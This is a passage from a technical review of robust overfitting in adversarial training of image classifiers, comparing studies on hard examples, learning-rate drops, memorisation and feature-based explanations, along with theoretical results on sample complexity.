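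Researchers trained a ResNet-18 on different subsets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs, using PGD training with ε = 8/255. Robust test accuracy didn't decline when they used the easiest images. The network overfitted as usual on random images. On the hardest images, it overfitted more, and training didn't produce a useful network. Ordinary training on the same kinds of subsets caused no severe overfitting.

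Liu and colleagues then trained on the whole dataset and tracked the loss on groups of images sorted by difficulty. Early in training, the loss fell fastest on the easiest group. Later, it fell fastest on the hard groups, while robust test error was rising. This timing suggests that fitting hard images causes the rise in error, but a lower learning rate could have caused both changes.

Hard images can still help training. When more and more images were added to the training set, starting with the easiest, the extra data improved the network as long as training stopped early. A related method reduces the influence of hard images by weighting each image according to the probability the network assigns to its correct label under attack. With a fast version of adversarial training and a WideResNet-34, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%, although the lower figure comes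 from the RobustBench leaderboard rather than the study's own run.

Their theory supports the claim about difficulty better than the claim about overfitting. For a linear classifier, they assume that the data come from several groups, where group k makes up a share p_k and its classes lie further apart as r_k increases. After adversarial training on group l alone, robust test error is

$$R(r_l,\varepsilon)=\sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l)-\varepsilon\big)$$

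where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Since g increases with r_l, training on an easier group gives a lower error. But another of their theorems shows that this classifier converges to the same boundary as one with ordinary training, whatever the budget. A larger ε raises the error only because the attack at test time is stronger. The linear model therefore can't explain why adversarial training in particular overfits, and it describes the end of training, not the decline before it.

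For nonlinear networks, they prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output can change with the input. The bound rises as the training images get harder, as the attack budget grows and as the network fits the attacked training data more closely. At ε = 8/255, their estimated upper limit on the constant was about 39 times as high after training on the hardest images as after training on the easiest. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't confirm it, because an upper limit can rise without the constant changing.

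### The case against small-loss examples

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained PreActResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets from 0 to 10/255. The networks overfit at large budgets, where the losses on training images varied widely, but not at small budgets, where most training images had a small loss.

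They then found that removing small-loss images at ε = 8/255 eliminated robust overfitting, while removing large-loss images left it almost unchanged. They report the same result on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a WideResNet-34-10, and under an ℓ2 budget. They contrast this result with the view of Yinpeng Dong and colleagues that large-loss images are responsible.

The studies by Yu and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues differ in how they define the images they remove and how they remove them. The attack can't explain their disagreement, because both main experiments use PGD training with the same budget, on the same dataset and with similar networks. Yu and colleagues use "strong adversary" to mean a larger budget, and both groups find that overfitting gets worse as the budget grows.

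| | Liu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Loss averaged over all of training | Loss at the current point in training |
| Comparison | With the other training images | With a fixed range of values |
| Can an image change category? | No | Yes |
| Removal | Train only on a chosen 10,000 images from the start | Remove small-loss images from the start, or large-loss images from about epoch 100 |
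| Result | No overfitting with only the easiest images | No overfitting without small-loss images |

An image can be hard by Liu and colleagues' definition, which uses its average loss over training, and still have a small loss late in training. Suppose one image has a loss of 2.5 for the first 100 epochs and 0.5 for the next 100, an average of 1.5. Another has a loss of 0.8 and then 0.1 over the same periods, an average of 0.45. The first image is much harder by this definition, but both have a small loss by epoch 150.

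"Small" loss also covers a wide range. In their final method, Yu and colleagues set the limit at a loss of 1.5 for CIFAR-10, which corresponds to a probability of only 22% for the correct label, low enough that the network can misclassify the image. Ramkumar and colleagues measured 92% robust accuracy on the training images at the end of PGD training. At that point, the great majority of the training set probably falls below the limit, including many images that were hard at first.

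Yu and colleagues describe removing small-loss images as a special case of their training method, in which any image whose loss is below the limit adds nothing to the loss of its batch. An image stops affecting the weights once the network fits it well enough, and can return if its loss rises again. The removal therefore prevents the network from fitting any image too closely, including images that were hard to begin with.

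In another experiment, they separated the images that already had a small loss before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 from those that reached a small loss afterwards. The second group, which the network fitted late, caused most of the overfitting. Liu and colleagues also describe hard images as those the network fits late. The two groups probably share many images, although neither study checks this.

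The result for large-loss images is harder to reconcile, because removing the images with the largest loss at epoch 100 should help if fitting hard images causes robust overfitting. Perhaps images of medium difficulty are enough to cause it. They would remain in the training set and reach a small loss after the learning rate drops. The experiment with the easiest 10,000 images would still show no overfitting, because it leaves out the medium ones too. The two removals are also hard to compare because the network had already trained on the large-loss images for 100 epochs before they were removed.

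Co-teaching gives some evidence that removing large-loss images can help. It trains two networks together, and in its original form each network passes only the images with the smallest loss to the other. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues found that it cut the gap under AutoAttack from 5.90 points to 1.11. It may have worked where a single removal failed because it filters images throughout training, or because it uses two networks.

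A decisive experiment would rank all the images by average loss, as Liu and colleagues do, and then apply the small-loss limit to only the hard half or only the easy half. If the limit worked only on the hard half, the two accounts would largely agree, but if it worked only on the easy half, hard images couldn't be the main cause.

### A lower limit on the loss

Removing images wastes data, so Yu and colleagues developed minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), which keeps small-loss images but raises their loss. The first of its two versions multiplies the loss ℓ of each small-loss image by ℓ_min/ℓ, where ℓ_min is the limit. The program treats this factor as fixed when computing the gradient, so if the limit is 1.5, an image with a loss of 0.15 has ten times its usual influence on the weights.

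The second version uses weight perturbation. Before each update, it shifts the weights in the direction that raises the total loss of the small-loss images:

$$v=\gamma\,\lVert\theta\rVert\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},\qquad g=\nabla_\theta\sum_{i:\ \ell_i\le\ell_{\min}}\ell_i$$

where γ sets the size of the shift. It then computes the loss of these images with the shifted weights θ + v. AWP works in a similar way but computes the shift from all the images in the batch. The table gives the results for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

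| Training | PGD-20, best (%) | PGD-20, last (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |
| AWP | 55.54 | 54.64 | 49.94 | 49.69 |

Loss scaling has almost no gap under PGD-20, but its accuracy falls by half under AutoAttack and ends far below that of plain PGD training. The small gap is weak evidence about the cause of overfitting, because a network with little robustness under AutoAttack also has less robustness to lose. Yu and colleagues knew that scaling the loss makes a network vulnerable to some attacks. They argue that this doesn't matter because the version exists only to test the cause of overfitting, but the vulnerability weakens that test.

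The weight-perturbation version is robust under both attacks, and in a WideResNet-34-10 it cut the gap under AutoAttack from 6.04 points to 0.09. But AWP, which doesn't single out small-loss images, also leaves almost no gap in the PreActResNet-18, so targeting those images isn't necessary for stopping the overfitting. Targeting them does seem to help a little, adding about 0.8 points to the best result under AutoAttack. The limit also needs tuning, because when Yu and colleagues raised it above 1.5 on CIFAR-10, robustness fell and training sometimes collapsed.

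### Memorisation in ordinary training: later layers or scattered neurons?

If robust overfitting comes from memorised examples, finding where a network stores them would link this cause to specific layers. The two main studies of this question disagree, and both used ordinary training with deliberately added wrong labels.

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, 2021) report that memorisation occurs mainly in the later layers. They gave random labels to part of the training set, half of it in some experiments, and trained networks until the networks fitted nearly all the images. Their main results come from VGG-16 on CIFAR-100. At each layer, they treated the activations for each class's images as a cloud of points and estimated how easily flat boundaries could separate the clouds. They did this twice for the relabelled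 images, grouping them first by their random labels and then by their true ones.

When test accuracy peaked, the later layers separated these images by their true labels, although the network had never trained on those labels. By the end of training, the later layers separated them by their random labels instead, and the true classes were harder to tell apart. The early layers had hardly changed. Stephenson and colleagues also report that resetting later layers to their weights from an earlier epoch restored much of the network's performance on new images.

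In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) dispute that memorisation is concentrated in particular layers. They gave wrong labels to 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, and trained two ResNets and a small vision transformer on these datasets. The mislabelled images contributed about as much to the gradients as the other 90%, but their contribution was not unusually large in any layer.

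They then replaced one layer at a time with its own weights from an earlier epoch. Until epoch 30, the network gave the assigned label to fewer than 20% of the mislabelled images. Yet restoring one of the final layers to its weights from before epoch 30 hardly reduced the trained network's accuracy on those labels. The layers whose replacement did reduce it varied between networks, and replacing them also reduced accuracy on correctly labelled images.

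Their retraining experiment is the strongest evidence against a special role for the last layers. In a ResNet-9, they reset one layer to its initial weights, froze the rest and retrained that layer using only correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network still predicted the wrong training labels for nearly all the mislabelled images. Because the reset layer was retrained without those images, the other layers must have kept the information needed to recognise them.

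Maini and colleagues got a clearer answer by studying individual neurons. They searched for the smallest set of neurons or channels whose removal changed the network's prediction for an image. Changing the prediction for a mislabelled image took only about a third as many removals as for a correctly labelled one, often around five, and the removed units were scattered across the layers. In another experiment, they assigned a small set of extra neurons to each image during training. Switching these neurons off afterwards lowered accuracy on the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images from 99% to 3%, with little effect on the rest.

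Both findings could be true. A few neurons in early layers could pass on details that identify single images, and later layers could use those details to assign the images to the wrong class. The clouds of activations would then change mainly in the later layers, as Stephenson and colleagues found, because a few neurons barely affect the shape of a whole class's cloud. But retraining a later layer wouldn't erase the memory, as Maini and colleagues found, because the identifying details would still reach it. CKA could also fail to detect these few neurons.

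*Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) tested transformers on 12 language classification tasks and found that the layers involved in memorisation depended on the task, so there may be no general answer. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) studied networks that had memorised wrong labels. Using the layers' outputs, it recovered much of the ability to predict the true labels without changing any weights. This suggests that later layers may not fully replace what they learned with memorised answers.

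### Applying these tests to robust overfitting

The results for wrong labels may not apply to adversarial training. In robust overfitting, the labels are mostly correct for the unaltered images, and the network memorises how to resist attacks on particular training images. The neurons it uses for this could be different from those that store wrong labels.

The replacement test of Maini and colleagues would suit this problem well. An experimenter could take a network at its last epoch, restore one stage to its weights from the best checkpoint, and measure robust accuracy on new images and on hard training images. If the early or later stages were responsible, restoring them should recover some of the lost test accuracy and reduce accuracy on the hard training images. Unlike FOMO's random resets, this would undo only the changes to a stage that occurred while the network was overfitting, so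 the experimenter would not have to choose how many weights to reset. However, the other stages would have adapted to the restored stage's last-epoch weights, so a drop in accuracy could also come from a mismatch between stages.

Retraining one stage at a time would help to separate these possibilities. The experimenter would reset a stage, freeze the others and adversarially retrain it on the training set without the hard images. If the network still resisted attacks on the hard images much better than on similar new ones, the other stages would have to hold the memorised information. If this happened for every stage in turn, the information would be spread across the network, and regularising the later stages might reduce overfitting simply by making stored details harder to use.

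## What does the network learn after the learning rate drops?

Memorisation alone doesn't explain why robustness on new images falls, because a network could memorise how to resist attacks on its training images and treat all other images as before. Three proposed explanations for the fall concern which features (patterns that help to predict the label) the network learns or abandons late in training. The first starts with the drop in the learning rate, after which robustness usually begins to decline.

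### Is the drop itself the cause?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,000 epochs, using ten-step PGD attacks with ε = 8/255. The network did not overfit while the learning rate stayed at 0.1, even by the end of training, but robust overfitting soon followed when they lowered the rate, whichever epoch they chose. They also varied the size of the drop at epoch 100, from no change to a factor of 20, and larger drops caused more overfitting.

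This is good evidence that lowering the rate triggers overfitting in this network. But the drop doesn't have to be sudden, because Wang and colleagues saw severe overfitting after about epoch 130 when the rate fell gradually, either linearly or along a cosine curve. This agrees with Rice and colleagues' SVHN results, which suggested that a low rate matters more than the drop itself.

Robust overfitting may not even require a low learning rate. Chengyu Dong and colleagues saw it in very long runs at a fixed learning rate, with a different network. The stability of the 1,000-epoch run may therefore depend on the size of the network or on the particular rate.

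A learning rate drop can also encourage overfitting in ordinary training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a five-point gap between training and test accuracy shortly after the first drop, at epoch 150. So the drop alone can't explain a decline specific to robustness.

### A game between attacker and learner

Wang and colleagues describe adversarial training as a game. The attacker is the PGD procedure that alters the images, and the learner is the procedure that updates the weights. The argument relies on non-robust features, which help to predict the label but which a small perturbation can reverse. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is non-robust if

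$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0\qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]<0$$

so it points to the correct class on average, but to the wrong one under the worst allowed change.

The argument has four steps, illustrated here with deer and horses:

1. At a high learning rate, the attack adds non-robust horse patterns to a training photograph of a deer, and the network answers "horse". The learner can't fit these patterns, so robustness stays level.
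2. At a lower rate, the learner can draw more complex boundaries around individual training images. The network now answers "deer" despite the horse patterns.
3. In the process, it learns a false link between some horse patterns and the label "deer".
4. At test time, the attacker starts from a new photograph of a horse. Before the drop, it had to add deer patterns to get the answer "deer". Now it can add the falsely linked horse patterns, which are easier to find from a photograph of a horse.

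The last step is hard to reconcile with accuracy on unaltered images, which rose from 81.6% at the best checkpoint to 84.7% at the end of PGD training. An unaltered horse photograph already contains horse patterns, so the false links would be expected to cause errors there too. The rest of the photograph must therefore outweigh the false links until an attack strengthens them. Wang and colleagues call their diagram of the process oversimplified.

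An experiment by Wang and colleagues directly supports the first two steps. They took perturbed training images that fooled the network, relabelled them with the network's wrong answers and continued with ordinary training. The network reached more than 55% accuracy on unaltered test images with their correct labels, compared with about 10% after training on random labels. The perturbations therefore contain real features of the wrong class.

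They also saved attacked images that had fooled the network at epoch 60 and tested them on checkpoints from epoch 150 onwards. When the learning rate stayed constant, the network classified fewer than 25% of the saved training images correctly. After the learning rate dropped, it classified most of them correctly, but the improvement did not carry over to test images.

### Do the false links exist?

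The most distinctive prediction is that if the network often mistook, for example, attacked deer for horses during training, it should later mistake attacked horses for deer more often on test images. For every pair of classes, Wang and colleagues compared training errors in one direction before the drop with the increase in test errors in the other direction afterwards. The correlation grew steadily after the drop but stayed close to zero when the learning rate was held constant. Test errors in the two directions also became more equal after the drop.

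The same correlation could arise without false links if the lower learning rate merely corrected an existing bias toward some classes. Before the drop, the network made similar errors on training and test images, and some classes were especially vulnerable. Suppose it predicted "horse" too often. It would mistake many deer for horses and few horses for deer in both sets. Correcting this bias would make it mistake more horses for deer and so produce the correlation. The correlation grew steadily, which fits false links better than a single correction, but doesn't rule out a gradual one.

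Two other tests are less specific. In one, Wang and colleagues attacked test images using successively later checkpoints, then ran the successful attacks through the epoch-60 checkpoint. As overfitting progressed, the epoch-60 checkpoint assigned fewer of these images to the same wrong class. They conclude that the attacks needed fewer patterns from that class. However, attacks generally transfer less well between networks that differ more, so other large changes in the network could have the same effect.

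In the other test, they added non-robust patterns to the training images, with changes of at most 4/255, and trained for ten more epochs from epoch 100. Stronger patterns reduced test robustness more, and this effect was much larger after the learning rate dropped than when it stayed constant. But they made these patterns by lowering the loss, so the patterns pointed to the correct class, whereas the proposed false links come from patterns that point to the wrong one.

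### Restoring the balance

If the learner has become too strong for the attacker, weakening the learner should help. ReBAT (ReBalanced Adversarial Training) does this by lowering the learning rate much less than usual and using a running average of the weights as the final network. It also adds a consistency term with weight λ to the loss, similar to FOMO's but applied only to attacked images.

The table gives robust test accuracy for the averaged PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255.

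| Rate divided by | λ | Best (%) | Last (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 49.89 | 43.83 | 6.06 |
| 10 | 10, then 60 | 50.56 | 48.98 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 50.38 | 46.95 | 3.43 |
| 4 | 4 | 51.00 | 49.02 | 1.98 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 50.81 | 50.58 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 51.13 | 51.22 | −0.09 |

With weight averaging, a small drop in the learning rate almost closes the gap without the extra term, which matters more when the drop is large. These results suggest a way around a problem in Rice and colleagues' experiments, where the network needed a low rate to become more robust but then overfitted. Averaging smooths out the fluctuations that a high rate causes, so it may provide much of the benefit of a low rate without letting the network fit the training images as closely. By epoch 200, robust training accuracy was about 65% with ReBAT, compared with over 80% in standard PGD training.

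ReBAT's success supports the claim that fitting the training attacks too closely causes overfitting, but it doesn't show that false links cause it. The correlation between opposite errors was weak with ReBAT, as the theory predicts, but the learning rate had hardly dropped. The run with a tenfold drop and the extra term would be a better control. If the correlation stayed weak in that run too, a correction caused by the lower learning rate would be a less likely explanation.

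### Are the unaltered images to blame?

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trace the cause to the unaltered images, which they call normal data, instead of the perturbations. Their experiment extends the group's 2022 finding that removing small-loss images prevents overfitting. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in three ways that differed only from epoch 100 onwards, when they changed the treatment of images whose loss under attack was below 1.5:

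- In the baseline run, they kept these images and their perturbations.
- In the second run, they removed both, so the images no longer contributed to training.
- In the third run, they removed only the perturbations and trained on the unaltered images.

Removing both the images and their perturbations greatly reduced robust overfitting, while removing only the perturbations left it severe. Since these two runs differ only in whether those images remain, Yu and colleagues conclude that the normal data cause the overfitting. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100, in a WideResNet-34-10 and with TRADES.

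That conclusion is too strong, because training on many images without perturbations encourages the network to use non-robust features. In a related experiment, setting the perturbation budget to zero for small-loss images lowered final accuracy under AutoAttack to 36.6%, compared with 41.4% at the usual 8/255. Ordinary training on these images could therefore have caused a new loss of robustness even if removing the perturbations eliminated the original cause.

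This uncertainty matters for the game explanation. If the false links come from patterns that the attack adds, removing the perturbations should prevent new false links from forming. The third run kept overfitting, which seems to contradict this, but only if it overfits for the same reason as the baseline run. Testing the third run for the correlation between opposite errors could help show whether it does.

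### Features that are robust only on the training images

Yu and colleagues explain their result with "non-effective features", which are robust for the network on training images but not on test images. Early in training, the network performs similarly on both sets, so most features that are robust on one are also robust on the other. As the network improves faster on the training images, more features become robust only on those images. Eventually the network learns mostly non-effective features, and its test robustness falls.

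The idea of "non-effective features" resembles Wang and colleagues' formal definition of a falsely memorised feature. The network can fit such a feature robustly on the training data after the learning rate drops but not before, although the feature isn't robust in general. The main difference is that Wang and colleagues also propose how the feature helps an attacker. Without that explanation, "non-effective features" is close to being another name for the robust generalisation gap. Yu and colleagues don't identify individual features. They use the share of small-loss images to estimate how well the network has learned the training data.

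The idea was tested in two ways. The first increases the attack budget for small-loss images, which should remove more of the non-effective features. The second applies AugMix, a method that mixes randomly altered versions of an image, to small-loss images until small-loss images make up no more than a chosen share of the batch. This should bring training performance closer to test performance.

Wang and colleagues also tried stronger attacks, but on all images and only after the learning rate had dropped. The table compares the two approaches for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Every test uses AutoAttack with ε = 8/255, whatever the training budget. Wang and colleagues' networks use averaged weights.

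| Training budget | Wang and colleagues, best (%) | Last (%) | Gap (points) | Yu and colleagues, best (%) | Last (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 45.17 | 36.61 | 8.56 |
| 8/255 | 49.89 | 43.83 | 6.06 | 47.74 | 41.42 | 6.32 |
| 12/255 | 50.99 | 47.66 | 3.33 | 48.59 | 45.36 | 3.23 |
| 16/255 | 49.58 | 48.53 | 1.05 | 49.11 | 46.24 | 2.87 |
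| 24/255 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 46.86 | 44.63 | 2.23 |

Stronger attacks reduced the gap in both studies but also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. At 16/255, that accuracy fell from 83.5% to 69.5% at Wang and colleagues' best checkpoint. Yu and colleagues write that the network shows almost no robust overfitting above a budget such as 16/255, but their results still show a gap of more than two points.

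Yu and colleagues' method also did little to reduce the gap between the best and last scores in a larger network. In a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, the gap was 6.45 points with the stronger attack and 6.57 without it. On CIFAR-100, the attack increased the gap from 3.03 to 4.00 points. The stronger attack still raised both scores, but these results don't fit the claim that it stops the network from learning the features responsible for the decline. This network may have needed a larger budget.

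The augmentation results are also mixed. Lowering the permitted share of small-loss images from 100% to 20% cut the gap under AutoAttack from 6.16 to 1.89 points, but it also lowered the best AutoAttack score from 47.77% to 45.18%. The best PGD-20 score rose from 52.17% to 55.99%, so the network had become better at resisting PGD-20 without becoming more robust to stronger attacks.

In the 2024 thesis *Exploring Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Yu argues that using too weak an attack contributes to robust overfitting. Yu also introduces a method that adjusts the attack to reach a specified loss instead of using a fixed budget, and reports that this prevents robust overfitting. The method is similar to Wang and colleagues' idea of strengthening the attacker to keep up with the learner.

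### Features shared between classes

A third explanation for the decline is that the network abandons useful features. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang) distinguishes features that belong to one class from cross-class features, which several classes share. Wheels, for example, help separate cars and trucks from animals, but not from each other.

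To measure how much a network uses shared features, they multiply each of the n activations entering the classifier by its weight for class i:

$$A_i(x)=\big(g(x)_1W_{i1},\ \ldots,\ g(x)_nW_{in}\big)$$

Here g(x) holds the activations and W holds the classifier's weights. They average these contributions over attacked test images of class i, then compute the cosine similarity C between the averages for each pair of classes. The sum of the positive similarities is the class attribution similarity (CAS):

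$$\mathrm{CAS}=\sum_{i\ne j}\max(C_{ij},0)$$

Suppose three features contribute (3, 2, 0) to "car" and (0, 2, 3) to "truck", where the second feature is wheels, which both classes share. The cosine similarity is 4/13, or about 0.31. If the wheels' contribution falls to 1 in both classes, the similarity falls to 0.10.

The table shows CAS and robust test accuracy for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with three budgets.

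| Training budget | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best | CAS, last | Accuracy, epoch 10 (%) | Accuracy, best (%) | Accuracy, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9 | 47.8 | 42.5 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8 | 38.7 | 34.1 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8 | 31.3 | 28.1 |

CAS rose until the best checkpoint and then fell sharply. Wei and colleagues found a similar fall on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under an ℓ2 budget and in a small vision transformer. They argue that features shared between classes help while the loss is large, but that the network later lowers its loss further by relying on features specific to one class. For example, wheels in a picture of a car also raise the score for "truck", which a one-hot label penalises. With softer labels from a teacher network, CAS and robust accuracy changed little between the best and last checkpoints.

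With a budget of 2/255, CAS also changed little, and the network overfitted less. Wei and colleagues attribute this to a less demanding loss, which lets the network keep its shared features. They support this with a linear model of three classes. Each feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ where it is present, and a penalty of strength λ keeps the weights small. Adversarial training then gives the class-specific features weight w₁ and the shared ones weight w₂:

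$$w_1=\frac{\mu-2\varepsilon}{\lambda},\qquad w_2=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\mu-2\varepsilon-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{\lambda}\right)$$

for ε below μ/2. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the shared features have 65% of the weight of the class-specific ones at ε = 0.1 and 29% at ε = 0.3, and disappear above about 0.36. Wei and colleagues also prove that increasing w₂ up to w₁ makes the correct class more likely to outscore the others under attack.

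The model explains why a larger budget discourages shared features, but it does not explain robust overfitting. Its loss averages over the whole data distribution, so training and test robustness are identical. It also describes only the final weights, whereas the explanation for robust overfitting depends on the network learning shared features first and losing them later.

CAS doesn't track robustness closely either. At 8/255, it was almost twice as high at epoch 10 as at the end, although the network was less robust then. The fall in CAS may partly be a side effect of fitting the labels more closely, which tends to separate the classes in the last layer. A better test would use a penalty to keep CAS high during training without softening the labels. If the network still overfitted, the loss of shared features could not be the main cause.

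*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* also points to a different mechanism, attributing the decline to memorised noise that an attacker can use to override robust features the network has learned. This is closer to learning false links than to forgetting features such as wheels. The two results are still compatible, because the evidence that the features survive comes from unaltered images, while Wei and colleagues measured CAS on attacked ones.

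### Comparing the predictions

All three explanations lead to similar predictions about when overfitting should be mild.

| Condition | False links | Non-effective features | Cross-class features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant high learning rate | Mild while the learner can't fit the attacks | Mild while training and test performance stay close | Mild while the training loss stays high |
| Small ε | Mild, because attacks add few non-robust features | Mild, because few features are non-robust | Mild, because the network keeps shared features |
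| Very large ε | Milder, because the learner can't fit the attacks | Milder, because training performance stays limited | Milder, because the network has fewer shared features to lose |

Only Wang and colleagues tested a constant learning rate over a long run. The other two predictions in that row follow from the explanations, but neither group tested them. Tracking CAS during the 1,000-epoch run would help test the cross-class explanation, because a large fall in CAS without overfitting would count against it.

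Wang and colleagues also varied the budget from 0 to 20/255 and found that overfitting peaked at around 10/255. Wei and colleagues' results agree at small budgets and at larger ones, where the gap in accuracy shrank from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. All three explanations predict less overfitting at both extremes, so these results can't show which one is right. Yu and colleagues' runs with small budgets don't test the prediction for small budgets, because they changed the budget only for small-loss images.

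None of the explanations identifies particular layers. CAS uses only the classifier and the activations entering it, so it can show that shared features contribute less to the final answer, but not where in the network this change occurs. Early layers may have stopped detecting wheels, or later layers may have stopped using that information. False links could also form at any depth. Applying Maini and colleagues' replacement test to one stage at a time, and measuring both CAS and the correlation between opposite errors, would help locate the change.

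## Why does adversarial training overfit when ordinary training does not?

The feature-based accounts describe what a network learns late in training. Theoretical work mostly addresses why robustness is hard to carry over to new images at all. Many of its results explain a persistent robust generalisation gap, but this gap can exist without the fall in robust test accuracy that defines robust overfitting.

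### Robustness can require more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed a simple model with two classes, whose means are θ and −θ. Each example is its class mean plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. They assume that θ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size, and that σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4).

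Under these assumptions, one labelled example is enough for ordinary accuracy. A linear classifier that uses the example as its weights (with the signs reversed if it comes from the second class) will very probably misclassify at most 1% of new examples. For robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, Schmidt and colleagues average n such examples. The robust error is then very probably at most 1% if

$$n\ \ge\ c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

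for budgets between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, where c is a constant. No other method can do much better. When θ is random and σ is proportional to d^(1/4), every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half if n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d.

A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, so √d is about 55. Suppose every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1 and σ is 3.7. With weights from a single example, the average score in favour of the correct class is about 3,072 on new examples, with a standard deviation of about 790, so errors are very rare. An attacker who changes every coordinate by 0.25 lowers the score by a quarter of the sum of the absolute weights, or about 2,350. That sum is large because the weights are mostly noise. The average score falls to about 720, and the classifier gets nearly a fifth of the examples wrong. Averaging ten examples removes much of the noise, so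 the same attack lowers the score by only about 960 and almost never succeeds.

Going from 32×32 to 64×64 images quadruples d. With ε fixed, the theorems imply that this roughly doubles the number of examples needed for robustness, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. The factor of 55 doesn't mean that CIFAR-10 needs 55 times as many images, because the theorems leave their constants unspecified and the logarithm in the lower bound reduces 55 to about 7. The budget ε is also relative to the distance between the class means, so 8/255 has no direct equivalent.

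The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each altered coordinate back to 1 or −1 does not. MNIST images are close to black and white, which may be why Schmidt and colleagues' network reached about 90% robust test accuracy on them, with only a small gap between training and test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy was 47%, about 50 points below training accuracy.

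This theory explains a persistent gap, but it can't explain why a network loses robustness it once had, because it doesn't include training time. The rounding step acts on the input, before any learned layer, and the theorems don't cover which layers of a deep network would overfit.

### Useful patterns that a robust network cannot use

In the worst case, robust classification can require exponentially more data than ordinary classification. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove this with an artificial problem whose dimension depends on the size of the training set. For 50,000 training examples, each input has 23 coordinates. The first 22 are each 1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of their roughly 4.2 million combinations. The last coordinate is a tiny number with the same sign as the label.

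An ordinary classifier needs only the last coordinate. An attacker can set that coordinate to zero. The classifier must then use the rule, but 50,000 examples determine at most 1.2% of it. Averaged over all possible rules, no learning algorithm can exceed 50.6% robust accuracy, although a classifier that used the full rule would be perfectly robust.

Real images are less extreme, because what a network learns from one photograph helps with others. But Prach and Lampert found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10 when they split the images into principal components and trained networks on some of them:

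| Components kept (of 3,072) | Share of variance | Ordinary test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | about 72% | about 43% |
| All but the first 512 | about 2% | about 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | about 39% |

With the first 16 and last 2,560 components, ordinary training reached 86% test accuracy, but robust training reached only 35% robust test accuracy. Ordinary training can therefore succeed with weak patterns that apply to new images. A robust network has to rely on stronger patterns, which may fit the training images but apply less well to new ones. This is the most direct explanation here of why the two kinds of training generalise so differently.

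The robust networks in these experiments were 1-Lipschitz, meaning their output can never change by more than their input does. Prach and Lampert measured the accuracy this property guarantees against ℓ2 changes of up to 36/255, so their figures aren't comparable with results under PGD. After 3,000 epochs, such networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training images robustly but did much worse on test images. Prach and Lampert call this "robust overfitting", but they compare training and test accuracy only at the end of training, so they show a persistent gap between the two, not a fall in test accuracy. The problem doesn't seem to depend on depth, since the theorem covers every learning algorithm and an eight-layer fully connected network did about as well as a deeper convolutional one.

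### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness states that, for certain data distributions, a network can fit noisy labels smoothly (with a bounded Lipschitz constant L) only if it has far more parameters than nd, where n is the number of examples and d is their dimension. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, while a PreActResNet-18 has roughly 11 million weights. Wu and colleagues later proved for a much wider range of data that L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d).

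More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect this law to robust generalisation. They assume squared loss, labels with noise variance σ² and a predictor with Lipschitz constant L. Let R be its training loss on unaltered examples and ρ the ℓ2 budget. The difference between robust test loss and robust training loss is then at least

$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\rho\big)^2$$

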